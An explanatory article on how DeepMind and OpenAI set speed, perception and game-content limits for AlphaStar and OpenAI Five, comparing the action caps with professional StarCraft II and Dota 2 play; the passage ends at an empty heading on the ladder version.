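# Speed limits, camera rules and restricted games: how AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were made to play fair

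## The games, the agents and the matches

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are computer programs that beat professional players at two commercial video games in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. The wins led to an argument about fairness, because both games run in real time and a program can issue commands faster and take in more at once than any person can. The developers therefore set limits for their agents (programs that act in an environment, here a game) and later revised several of them. Such a fair-play specification defines the speed, perception and game content under which a program's win should count. Critics of AlphaStar's first matches thought its limits were far too loose. They said the program's superhuman speed and precision had made the fight unfair, Scientific American reported.

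### Two games in real time

StarCraft II, by the American developer Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game with a science-fiction setting. Competitive matches are usually one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player uses these to construct buildings, research technology and raise an army. Whoever loses all their buildings loses the game, which can last a few minutes or an hour. Each player also picks one of three races. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, describes the races as they were in the original StarCraft of 1998: Terran units are versatile; Protoss units are strong but slow, and take many resources to make; and Zerg units are weak but take few resources, and overwhelm by numbers. Professionals mostly specialise in one race. No single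 strategy beats all the others, so players have to find out what their opponent is building and respond to it.

Fog of war hides enemy units unless the player has units of their own nearby, so players must send scouts to find the rest. The screen also limits what players see. It shows one part of the map in detail beside a coarse overview of the whole, and the player has to keep moving the detailed view, called the camera, to wherever something needs doing. Fog of war is a rule of the game that binds everyone who plays it, but a program with a direct connection to the game engine can do without the screen.

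Players divide their work into micro, the moment-to-moment control of individual units, especially in combat, and macro, the management of economy, production and technology over the whole game. Good micro keeps units alive for longer, and good macro usually yields the larger army. Players must divide their time between the two, because they can't order new soldiers while steering others out of enemy fire. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts, whose *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) is the fullest outside account of the matches, points out that an outnumbered player can often still win a fight through better control of single units. The game runs in real time and updates 22.4 times a second at its "fast" setting. A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with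 which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers, puts human players at between 30 and 300 APM. Professionals often spike above 500.

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, requires a different kind of dexterity. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the central structure of the enemy base. Each player controls a single character, called a hero, chosen before the match. The game had 117 heroes when OpenAI Five played. Players earn gold by killing small computer-controlled soldiers that march across the map, and they spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Dota 2 also has fog of war, though teammates share what they see. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes. Because each player moves one hero rather than an army, fast clicking helps less than it does in StarCraft. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep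 Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) consider reaction time the key measure of human dexterity in Dota 2 and APM the key measure in StarCraft.

### How the agents learned

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. A neural network first learned to imitate people by predicting each action in recorded human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the version that played online in 2019 learned from 971,000 replays from roughly the top fifth of players, and then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and shifts towards those that earn more. At this stage AlphaStar played against other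 agents in a league. The main agents practised against all past members of the league, while "exploiters" practised finding weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of all these agents joined the pool of opponents at intervals. An agent that plays only its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies, since strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. The agents of December 2018 came from an earlier league of the same general kind, which ran for 14 days. *AlphaStar* (DeepMind, 2019) reports that each agent went through up to 200 years of play in that time.

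The main reward was +1 for winning the game, 0 for a draw and −1 for losing. It gave no extra credit for playing like a human, so a battle won through clicking that no human could match counted as much as one won through a clever ambush.

Other parts of the training did push the agents towards human habits. Some of the time, Vinyals and colleagues gave their main agents extra "pseudo-rewards" for following a build order (the sequence in which a player makes the first buildings and units) taken from a human game. They also penalised an agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. Both measures were meant to help with exploration, because an agent trying things at random will almost never find a working plan that is thousands of steps long. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to good results. The additions kept AlphaStar's strategy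 close to that of humans, and probably its speed as well, since DeepMind attributed the agent's moderate average speed in 2018 partly to imitation. But the penalty only discouraged departures from human play, so it could not set a firm speed limit. In the 2019 version, a separate layer of software between the agent and the game enforced the limit by holding back excess actions.

OpenAI Five began with random parameters and learned by playing against itself. OpenAI (2018) reported in the post *OpenAI Five* that it used no human replays. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes. In 80% of training games the current version played itself, and in the rest it played older versions to keep it from settling into one narrow way of playing. At first the heroes walked about aimlessly, but after several days of training they had picked up basic human strategies. Because learning from a single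 reward at the end of a long game is slow, the team also rewarded intermediate results that human players generally consider good, such as gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, and deducted points when a hero died. They subtracted the enemy team's average from each hero's total, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. By April 2019 the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019) in *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*.

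OpenAI Five was trained almost entirely without human data. Berner and colleagues chose the rewards based on their own familiarity with the game and wrote fixed scripts for some decisions, including which items to buy. During training they varied those purchases at random, sampling from what people usually buy for each hero. They say this is the only place where the system relied on data from human games.

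### Why the developers wanted limits

Researchers had been writing StarCraft bots for years before AlphaStar, and many were extremely fast because a bot can send a separate order to every unit it owns. According to DeepMind, most existing bots sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of APM throughout a game. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, measured the Overmind, a bot from the University of California, Berkeley, that had won the StarCraft AI Competition. The Overmind averaged 3,397 APM and often passed 10,000 in battle. It relied mainly on the mutalisk, a flying unit that benefits from constant steering because it can move and attack at the same time.

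*Automaton 2000 micro bot*, a forum post by two StarCraft II enthusiasts, describes a script they wrote to send 100 zerglings, which are small and cheap Zerg fighters, against 20 siege tanks, whose shells hurt everything near the point of impact. The script worked out which zergling a tank would fire at next and moved the others away before the shell landed. All the tanks died and 19 zerglings lived, with the script making about 8,000 actions per minute. When the two tried this sort of control by hand, they "failed horribly". The siege tank's cost and power make sense only if no player can control units as the script did.

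Speed alone did not make the bots good players, however. Weber's own bot, EISBot, averaged 207 APM and frequently beat the Overmind, and Weber concluded that bots did not need a speed cap to make matches against people fair. In 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots 4–0 in 27 minutes total. One of the bots was making 19,000 actions per minute, while top players manage 600 at most. Song attributed the bots' defeat to excessive caution, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*.

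That doesn't mean AlphaStar needed no cap. Weber was comparing one bot with another, and Song's opponents played bad strategy very quickly. Once a program decides well enough to trouble a professional, unlimited speed can settle the fights that its decisions leave open, and no one can tell from the score whether speed or decisions won the match. Vinyals and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019. They argued that Blizzard designed StarCraft around people with physical limits, and that taking the limits away "changes the nature of the game". They added that the speed of earlier bots, and the ability of some to view the entire map at once, made comparison with humans hard and invalidated certain strategies. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind had already modelled their research interface on the human one, partly so that agents would not need superhuman APM to instruct each unit separately.

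### The matches

OpenAI Five's first big public test, the Benchmark of August 2018, was against five strong players, four of whom had played Dota professionally. Later that month it played at The International, the game's annual world championship. In April 2019 it played OG, the reigning world champions. A few days after that match, OpenAI opened the program to the public for a long weekend under the name OpenAI Five Arena.

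AlphaStar's first opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both of the professional club Team Liquid. AlphaStar played Protoss, the race MaNa specialised in, while TLO was a Zerg professional who played Protoss for these matches. DeepMind kept both series secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game, live, against a prototype that had to move a camera. In July 2019 Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited European players to opt in to games against AlphaStar on the ladder, the ranked online competition, where it would play anonymously.

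The Dota 2 results below come from the list of major matches in Berner and colleagues. Details of the opponents come from OpenAI's *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (2018) and *The International 2018* (2018). The StarCraft dates come from Korzekwa.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Benchmark team | Won 2–1; lost the game in which the audience picked its heroes |
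| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret (private) | Lost 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, at The International | Lost |
| 23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of Chinese star players, at The International | Lost |
| 5 October 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Lithium (private) | Won 3–0 |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar | TLO (private) | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar | MaNa (private) | Won 5–0 |
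| 16 January 2019 | OpenAI Five | SG Esports (private) | Won 4–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, camera prototype | MaNa | Lost |
| 1 February 2019 | OpenAI Five | Alliance (private) | Won 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams in the public Arena | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |
| From July 2019 | AlphaStar | Players on the European ladder | Reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races |

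The Arena total includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins for OpenAI Five. DeepMind published the ladder results in *Nature* on 30 October 2019.

Three kinds of rules applied to these agents. Rules on speed govern how many actions an agent may take in a given time and how soon it can respond to an event. Rules on perception govern how much of the map the agent receives at once and whether it has to move a camera to see the rest. Rules on game content determine which heroes, items, races and maps are in play. OpenAI and DeepMind relied on different kinds. OpenAI reduced the game, to 17 heroes by the time of the OG match, and gave its agents all the information a human player could look up, all at once. DeepMind's ladder version of AlphaStar had a camera and a cap on its actions and played every race, and Vinyals and colleagues contrasted it with OpenAI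 Five on this point. The AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa, though, had no camera to move, was less restricted in how often it could act, and played a single race on a single map.

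## How the action-rate limits were written and what they allowed

An action cap has to specify how many actions are allowed, the time window over which they are counted, and what counts as one action. Although its stated rates look moderate, AlphaStar's first cap let the agent act several times faster for a second or two, because its shortest window was five seconds.

### AlphaStar's first cap

Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar team with David Silver, described the limits in January 2019, the day after the broadcast. The agent could make at most 600 APM over 5-second periods, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. If it issued more, the software dropped the excess. Vinyals said the values came from human statistics and that the team had consulted TLO and Blizzard about APM.

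These rates are easier to understand as action counts. A limit of 600 APM over 5 seconds allows 50 actions (600 × 5/60). The other limits allow 100 actions in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in 60 seconds, and the agent had to keep within all four at once. The permitted rate falls as the window grows because people can click very fast in a fight but can't keep it up for a whole minute.

The cap let the agent spread its 50 actions over the five seconds in any way. It could take all 50 in one second, a momentary rate of 3,000 APM, which is close to the average that Weber measured for the Overmind bot. The software would then drop everything the agent tried to do for the next four seconds, but this would matter little if the first second had already decided the fight.

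Six such bursts of 50 actions use up the 60-second budget of 300 exactly. Any 30 seconds can hold three of them, which is 150 of the 160 actions allowed, and any 15 seconds can hold two. An agent that fired one burst every ten seconds would therefore satisfy all four limits and average an unremarkable 300 APM, while sitting idle for 54 seconds of every minute. The second burst could also come five seconds after the first, as long as the third waited another ten.

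This assumes that the limit applied to every possible five-second window. Vinyals did not say whether it did. If the count instead restarted at fixed times, the agent could have taken 50 actions at the end of one period and 50 more at the start of the next, for a total of 100 actions in two seconds.

The rule allowed 3,000 APM on paper, but the agent's design probably kept it slower. The version that Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019 chose one action per step, and each step lasted at least one game update, or 45 milliseconds, which limited it to about 22 decisions per second. If the 2018 agent worked the same way, it needed a little over two seconds to make 50 separate decisions, a rate of roughly 1,300 APM. That is less than half the rate on paper but more than twice the 600 in the rule.

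### How the agent could save its actions

AlphaStar could save its actions for when they mattered by choosing how long to wait between them. Each action specified how many game updates to let pass before the agent looked at the game and acted again. According to Silver, the agent first learned these waits from human games, so it typically clicked about as often as people do, and reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten them. Since the main reward was for winning, training would favour long waits in quiet stretches and short ones in battle if that won more games.

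The agent needed only four idle seconds to have the full 50 actions available, provided it had not been busy earlier in the minute, and two figures suggest that it usually had not. Vinyals said that a game without camera moves took about 1,000 moves and that the average game lasted ten minutes, which gives about 100 moves a minute. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark built on recorded human games, gives a similar rate. It kept only the moments at which a player acted, along with the delay before the next one. This made the recordings 12 times shorter, which implies one action every 12 game updates, or about 110 a minute.

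Both figures are well under half of the 300 that the first cap allowed. So the longer windows probably constrained AlphaStar only in unusually busy stretches, and most of the restriction came from the 5-second limit, which was the most lenient about bursts.

The missing camera contributed to this, because a person uses a good part of their clicks to look around, while the AlphaStar of December 2018 could use all of its actions for commands. Vinyals said that games with camera moves could be two to three times as long, counted in moves.

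### The game's count and the developers' count

Viewers noticed that the game's display showed AlphaStar above 1,000 APM in battle, which seemed to contradict a cap of 600. Both numbers can be right, because StarCraft II counts actions differently from how DeepMind did.

The game counts a command with a target, such as an order to attack or put up a building, as two actions. It counts a command without a target, such as an order to stop or train a soldier, as one. A right-click, a selection of units and the use of a control group (a saved selection that the player can recall with a key) also count as one each. The game doesn't count camera movements. Replays show the average action rate for the game so far and a "current" rate over the last five seconds. DeepMind's cap instead counted each action the agent sent through its interface as one.

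If AlphaStar used all 50 actions it was allowed in 5 seconds on targeted commands, DeepMind would count 600 actions per minute (APM), exactly the limit. The game would count the same commands as 100 actions and display 1,200 APM.

For other tasks the two counts differ because the agent and the person take different steps. A player who wants a new soldier while watching a fight elsewhere might move the camera to the base, select a building, order the soldier and move the camera back. The game counts two of those four inputs. AlphaStar could do the same with one action, because each of its actions specified both the command and the units to carry it out. A cap of 300 on the agent's actions therefore allows it to do more than a person whose display shows 300 APM.

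Spam clicking, by contrast, wasted some of AlphaStar's action budget. Vinyals pointed out that AlphaStar had picked up the habit from the human games it imitated, often repeating move orders that changed nothing. The game's second measure, EPM, is meant to leave out actions without effect, such as selecting a unit that is already selected. EPM would be a natural unit for a cap, but someone has to decide which actions are superfluous. Liquipedia's player-written article *Actions per Minute* discusses programs that calculated effective APM for the first StarCraft. It calls their idea of a "redundant" command a strong assumption, because it presupposes one universally effective way to handle the game.

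### The 2019 replacement: 22 actions in five seconds

For games on the European ladder, DeepMind replaced the four limits with one, a maximum of 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5-second window. Vinyals and colleagues say that the monitoring layer, the software that enforced this limit, created an "action economy" in which the agent had to prioritize its actions.

The later limit of 22 actions per 5 seconds also capped the total over longer periods. The agent could take at most 264 actions a minute, 12% fewer than the 300 allowed under the first cap. DeepMind made the largest cuts to short bursts, where critics had said the advantage lay: the limit fell by more than half over 5 seconds (from 50 actions to 22), about a third over 15 seconds (from 100 to 66), and about a sixth over 30 seconds (from 160 to 132).

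The new cap still allowed bursts. An agent that made all 22 actions within one second reached a momentary rate of 1,320 APM. That is a new action at practically every update of the game, so over one second the cap allowed about as many actions as the game's update rate did. The agent could repeat such a burst twelve times a minute, once in every window. But an agent acting at every update had to stop after one second under the new cap, whereas the old cap let it continue for more than two.

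Comparing 22 with 50 is also imprecise because the two caps counted different things. The cap of 50 counted all of the agent's actions, while the cap of 22 excluded duplicates, a term that Vinyals and colleagues do not define. In their list of what an agent specifies with each action, a "repeat" field determines whether to issue the action several times, and the exemption probably covered those repetitions. Repeating a move order achieves nothing, but repeating an order to train a soldier produces a second soldier, so if those repetitions were also exempt, the agent had somewhat more than 22 useful actions.

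The APM displayed by the game suggests that the exemption mattered. Even if the game had counted each of the 22 actions as a selection plus a targeted command, the total would be 792 APM, but Vinyals and colleagues report a peak of 1,192 for the Zerg agent. Repeated commands that the cap ignored may explain the difference, or the peak may come from a stretch shorter than five seconds. They describe conversion between the agent's actions and the game's APM as "non-trivial".

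The second cap was stricter than it appears, because the ladder agent now had to move a camera. Moving the camera was one of the agent's actions, so looking around presumably used up part of the 22 actions allowed.

### OpenAI Five's fixed spacing

OpenAI limited its program's action rate by having it observe the game and choose an action for each hero only on every fourth frame. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, so this allowed each hero 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. Berner and colleagues say they skipped frames both to run the games faster in training and to bring the program's reactions closer to human ones.

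With this spacing, the program can't save up unused actions. A hero that stands still for a minute has no more actions available afterwards than one that was busy throughout, and neither can exceed 450 actions a minute, even briefly.

The rule had one small gap. Each action carried a delay of zero to three frames, which let the program choose the exact frame on which to act. If it delayed one action to the last frame of its group and took the next without delay, the two would come a thirtieth of a second apart. But the program still had only one action per group of four frames, so the delay could raise the maximum number of actions in any one second only from eight to nine. Berner and colleagues found that the program did not learn to use the delay, and that acting at the start of each group worked better.

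OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the program averaged about 150 to 170 actions a minute and confirmed the theoretical maximum of 450. The average was a little over a third of the maximum, which fits the design, since the program could choose to do nothing at any step.

DeepMind had used the same kind of rule before AlphaStar. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues ran experiments in which agents acted once every 8 game updates. They equated this to about 180 APM, which they considered reasonable for an intermediate player, though at 22.4 updates per second it comes to 168. After the January broadcast, some people who had assumed the old limit still applied were surprised that AlphaStar had gone far beyond 180.

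The effect of a spacing rule also depends on what counts as one action. *TStarBots* (2018) describes StarCraft II agents that learned to beat the game's built-in opponents. One of these agents could take a single "macro action" every 32 frames, or a few dozen a minute. Its APM was still about 400 to 800, because each macro action triggered a series of ordinary commands. There must have been around ten or more of these commands per macro action on average, and the rule did not space them out.

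### Budgets, spacing and human speed

The table shows the most actions each rule allowed within a given time. The AlphaStar figures assume sliding windows and ignore the agent's own technical limits, and the OpenAI Five figures leave out the delay option. The columns are not directly comparable, because the rules define an action differently and a command to one Dota hero does less than a command to a StarCraft army.

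| Time | DeepMind's 2017 experiments | AlphaStar, first cap | AlphaStar, 2019 cap | OpenAI Five, per hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 50 | 22 | 8 |
| 5 seconds | 14 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| 15 seconds | 42 | 100 | 66 | 113 |
| 30 seconds | 84 | 160 | 132 | 225 |
| 60 seconds | 168 | 300 | 264 | 450 |

OpenAI Five's cap allowed the most actions per minute, but far fewer per second than AlphaStar's. Comparing only the per-minute figures is therefore misleading, because OpenAI's cap was much stricter than either of DeepMind's on the sudden bursts of actions in fights that people objected to in AlphaStar.

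The drawback of spacing actions is that a single minimum interval limits both the peak and the average rate. To hold AlphaStar to the same 264 actions per minute (APM), DeepMind would have had to set the interval at about 227 milliseconds. The agent could then never have exceeded 264 APM, even briefly, although professionals often spike above 500. An interval of 120 milliseconds would have permitted 500 APM, but the agent could have kept that up for the entire game, which people do not do. This drawback matters less in Dota 2, where fast clicking is less of an advantage.

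A budget over several time windows can limit peak and average action rates separately, which is a good reason to prefer it for StarCraft. However, it doesn't control how actions are spaced within the shortest window. DeepMind could have covered most of that gap by adding a 1-second limit of, say, ten actions, or by requiring at least 100 milliseconds between actions, but neither of its published caps included such a rule.

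Even a well-chosen set of windows matches only the upper limit of human speed. Under the first cap, an agent could have alternated five seconds at 600 APM with five seconds of rest, spending half of every game at a speed meant only for peaks. This pattern would have stayed within the human range in every window, but no human plays a whole game that way.

A third kind of limit, which neither company wrote, would match the whole distribution of human speeds. It would let the agent reach 600 APM in a 5-second stretch no more often than professionals do, and likewise for every other speed. A developer could enforce it by drawing the action budget for each stretch at random from records of human games, but the agent might then get a small budget in the middle of a battle, when a person would have sped up. A better version would draw from records of similar situations. Training on human games moved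 AlphaStar's speeds closer to the human distribution but did not force them to match it. Vinyals and colleagues published the agent's distribution of speeds beside that of human players as an after-the-fact check.

Matching the distribution would still leave two problems. Human records include many spam clicks, so an agent with the same APM but less waste would have an advantage. Vinyals and colleagues also acknowledge that people's clicks tend to get less accurate as they get faster, whereas a program can carry out quite different actions precisely from one step to the next. After the January matches, one viewer suggested building this trade-off into the rules. A click 100 milliseconds after the previous one would land at random within a wide area, while a click after ten seconds would land exactly where the agent aimed it. The agent could then act at any speed, but its rapid clicks would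 often miss.

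## How fast AlphaStar and the professionals played

DeepMind published a chart alongside the broadcast of 24 January 2019 showing that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in the December matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind called AlphaStar's average significantly lower than the professionals' but said the agent's actions might be more precise. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* also noted that AlphaStar's average was below TLO's, and credited the wins to strategies learned from past matches rather than to speed.

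TLO's apparent average of 678 APM over whole games was hard to believe, especially as he was playing a race he did not specialise in. Scientific American puts professionals at more than 300 APM, and DeepMind's researchers had described speeds above 500 as spikes. On 29 January DeepMind added a clarification to the chart, attributing TLO's high count to rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds down a key, and to the key bindings he used for moving units between control groups. Alex Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, wrote that these bindings produce many actions that do nothing, and considered MaNa's numbers a better guide to professional speed.

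TLO's high APM may be partly due to his usual race, Zerg. *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024), a paper on StarCraft II replay data, found that Zerg players have a higher APM than players of the other two races. TLO may have kept his Zerg habits when he switched to Protoss.

Without TLO, the chart compares AlphaStar with one person. AlphaStar's mean speed was 29% below MaNa's, but Irpan pointed out that its distribution had a longer tail, with top speeds well beyond MaNa's. One viewer complained that the broadcast had pooled the two professionals' figures. In the pooled data, TLO's phantom actions masked the speeds at which AlphaStar had outpaced MaNa. DeepMind conceded in the last sentence of its clarification that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes higher than both players', but did not say by how much.

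The 277 actions a minute in DeepMind's chart is also well above the roughly 100 moves a minute implied by Vinyals's figures. The two agree fairly well if the chart used the game's own count and the game counted a typical AlphaStar move as three actions, one for selecting the units and two for a command with a target.

### Actions and effective actions

Suppose a player right-clicks to send soldiers across the map, then right-clicks the same spot five more times while they walk. The game counts six actions, although only the first changes anything. Effective actions per minute (EPM) is supposed to count only the first. A player who did this 50 times in a minute would have an APM of 300 and an EPM of 50.

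Korzekwa tried this on himself in two games against StarCraft II's built-in opponent. He averaged 50 APM when he played normally and 130 when he added pointless clicks and control-group switches. He thought the two games went about equally well, though he did not keep up the extra clicking during fights.

EPM depends on which actions the counting rule treats as useless. According to Liquipedia, one program for the first StarCraft discarded orders for units the player did not yet have the resources to build, selections not followed by a command, repeated orders to the same spot, and very fast repetition in general. Some of these actions have a purpose. A player may select a building to check its progress, and on a poor connection a repeated order is more likely to get through. The rule also favours some styles of play. The constant steering that keeps a flock of mutalisks together counts as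 effective, while repeated orders to a large ground army on a slow connection may not.

Two players who look around the map equally often can have different APM scores, depending on how they move the view. *apm types*, a help page for a StarCraft II replay tool, explains that centring the view on a group of units by pressing its hotkey twice counts towards both APM and effective APM, while moving the view by clicking on the minimap counts towards neither.

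EPM is still better than APM for comparing AlphaStar with MaNa, because it removes much of the activity that has no bearing on a fight. But it is also an average unless someone measures it over short stretches, and DeepMind published no such measurements for the December games.

### Pietikäinen's argument

Soon after the broadcast, Aleksi Pietikäinen published an essay disputing DeepMind's account of AlphaStar's speed. Boing Boing reprinted its three main claims. The first was that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision. The second was that DeepMind said it had ruled out actions that are physically impossible for people, but had failed to do so and most likely knew it. The third was that DeepMind had failed probably because AlphaStar could not unlearn the human habit of spam clicking.

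Pietikäinen put AlphaStar's speed in battle at more than 1,000 actions per minute (APM) over five-second periods and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Irpan also reports that viewers saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM. These numbers are consistent with DeepMind's cap because of how the game counts actions.

Korzekwa found professionals making more than 600 APM over five seconds, so Pietikäinen's earlier claim that the fastest human player cannot sustain more than 500 APM for more than a second or two is wrong if it covers all actions. The claim is much more plausible for useful actions, which are the ones that matter in a fight. DeepMind's clarification about effective bursts supports this narrower claim, at least for MaNa and TLO.

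The last part is a conjecture about what happened during development. AlphaStar had learned from human games to spam click. Under a strict cap, these useless clicks would have left the agent too few actions to experiment with during training, so DeepMind had to loosen the cap. The agent then learned to use the extra actions to control units in battle, and it settled on strategies that depend on superhuman bursts of actions.

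Vinyals answered complaints about AlphaStar's speed by saying that its limits came from human statistics and that many of its actions were spam copied from people, so its effective actions per minute (EPM) were substantially lower than its actions per minute (APM). This is a fair reply to anyone who took the 1,000 APM on the display at face value, but it doesn't settle the matter. A cap based on human statistics that include spam clicks and held keys will be far above the speed at which people fight. AlphaStar could also have had a modest EPM over a whole game and a very high one for the few seconds that decided a battle.

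Vinyals's reply confirms the first step of the conjecture, but the rest, which Pietikäinen himself presented as a suspicion, was never shown. DeepMind has not described trying a stricter cap on these agents and giving it up because of spam. Its 2017 experiments used a slower rule, but for different agents, and the change alone does not show why DeepMind made it.

Readers at the time also noticed a gap in the conjecture's logic. Useless clicks don't help win fights, so if AlphaStar's bursts were mostly spam, they were less unfair than they looked. If the bursts were mostly useful actions, spam doesn't explain them. Pietikäinen's account works only if spam first led DeepMind to loosen the cap, further training then turned the spare actions into useful ones, and DeepMind did not tighten the cap again.

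Readers also proposed simple remedies, such as deleting useless clicks from the recorded games before training or deducting a tiny amount of reward for every action. Neither is certain to work, but they make it more likely that DeepMind had a choice.

The 2019 version of AlphaStar also began by imitating people, yet it reached Grandmaster under the stricter, later cap. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in a simplified setting too, and found that halving this cap made almost no difference to their strength. So imitation did not make a strict cap unworkable in general. But if the later cap's exemption for duplicates covered repeated orders, DeepMind had stopped counting at least some of the agent's spam toward the limit, as one would expect if spam had been using up part of the allowance.

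DeepMind was accused of knowingly misleading people. Whether or not anyone intended it, emphasising average speed was misleading, because a newcomer would not have known to ask about speed in battle, as an expert would, and would have taken AlphaStar's lower average as the answer. But DeepMind also released the replays of all the games, so outsiders could check.

### Speed in combat

Korzekwa used those replays to compare AlphaStar with professionals in combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, then found 51 replays of tournament games in which at least one of them had played. He used 15. Some of the others were too old to open in the current version of the game, and he left out the rest because they repeated players, maps or pairings of races, or because he already had enough data.

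For each player, he used a replay tool called Scelight to find the three highest peaks in APM, averaged over five-second intervals. He then watched those moments to see whether the player was mainly fighting. He also recorded two to four other five-second stretches in which the player was mainly fighting. He used much the same approach for AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa.

The second of those games shows why he separated combat from the rest. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average over the whole game (270 APM to 180) and in peak five-second rate (615 to 495).

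MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Korzekwa didn't know why, but suggested MaNa might have been warming up his fingers or keeping an eye on two things at once. The switching probably made little difference to the game.

AlphaStar reached its peak speed near the end of the game, in the battle that probably won it. Its peak was lower than MaNa's, but nearly all of its actions at that point went into combat. It moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, avoiding places where the units would be vulnerable. It concentrated fire on the weakest enemy units first and used a special ability to lift others off the ground and disable them. Once most of MaNa's army was gone, it attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders to keep production going at home.

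These figures are lower than DeepMind's averages and the speeds viewers saw on the display, largely because Scelight appears to count actions differently from the game. If Scelight counts a command with a target once rather than twice, 495 APM made up largely of such commands would appear on the game's display as closer to 1,000. Korzekwa's numbers can therefore be compared with each other but not with Pietikäinen's.

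Across the 15 professional games, players frequently reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat, most peaks were between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. Korzekwa found that these higher peaks included spam clicks or orders to buildings at home. He could not say with confidence that any player had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without counting such actions.

One of his examples is Serral, then among the best players in the world, who made about 100 actions in ten seconds just after a pair of battles. About a third of those actions came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into new soldiers. This was difficult, but it did not require 100 separate decisions or 100 accurate clicks.

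AlphaStar's peaks in combat were higher. In the win where it needed the least speed, its five-second peak was just under 500 APM. Across the five games, Korzekwa found 14 occasions when it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six when it averaged more than 500 for more than five seconds. He saw no misplaced clicks, spam or switching between control groups in these bursts. Vinyals's remark about spam can still be true of the rest of the game, but it does little to explain the high APM in fights.

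| Five-second peaks, in Scelight's count | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside combat | Frequently 550–600 | Not reported |
| Typical peak in combat | 200–350 | 14 spells above 400, six longer ones above 500 |
| Highest confident figure in combat | 400–450 | Above 500 |
| Lowest combat peak by a winner | 215 | Just under 500 |

Korzekwa thought the last row might be the most relevant for setting a cap. If a professional can win a tournament game without exceeding 215 APM in combat, a limit around that level would not be unreasonable for a program. AlphaStar peaked at more than twice that rate in its slowest win. Korzekwa admitted that he may have missed a faster moment by the professional in the tournament game.

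His results also show that a cap based on a professional's top speed can be too high. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) had suggested limiting bursts to 700 APM, roughly in line with MaNa's numbers, but MaNa's top speed in game two came from tapping between two groups at the start. By Scelight's count, a cap of 700 would let an agent fight more than one and a half times as fast as any professional in Korzekwa's sample, and it would not have slowed AlphaStar at all in game two.

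Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in the study. He found his players by asking a small number of Reddit users and some friends, who may have overlooked someone faster. He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert at the game. Scelight seemed to place events a few seconds away from when they happened. This is a serious problem with five-second intervals, because some of the counted actions may have come before or after the fight. The five-second length was also somewhat arbitrary. Scelight left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not checked its code closely for other exclusions.

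He examined only fifteen games, and only a handful of moments in each, so he could easily have missed a faster human fight. But he looked for fast players of any race, which should have raised the human figures, if anything. The gap in typical speeds is large enough that errors of a few seconds probably don't explain all of it. He has good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than professionals usually do, but weaker evidence of exactly where the human limit lies.

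A former semi-professional player, commenting on Korzekwa's study, argued that the 400 to 450 APM it found is largely a limit on how fast people think. The player said that people's speed outside combat shows they can press keys and click fast enough to control units individually, but they are slower in a real fight because they have to work out what to do. Other commenters replied that precision also matters, since a person may misclick or fail to pick out the right unit in a crowded battle. APM doesn't separate these effects, because slow decisions and careful clicks both lower the count.

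### The version on the ladder

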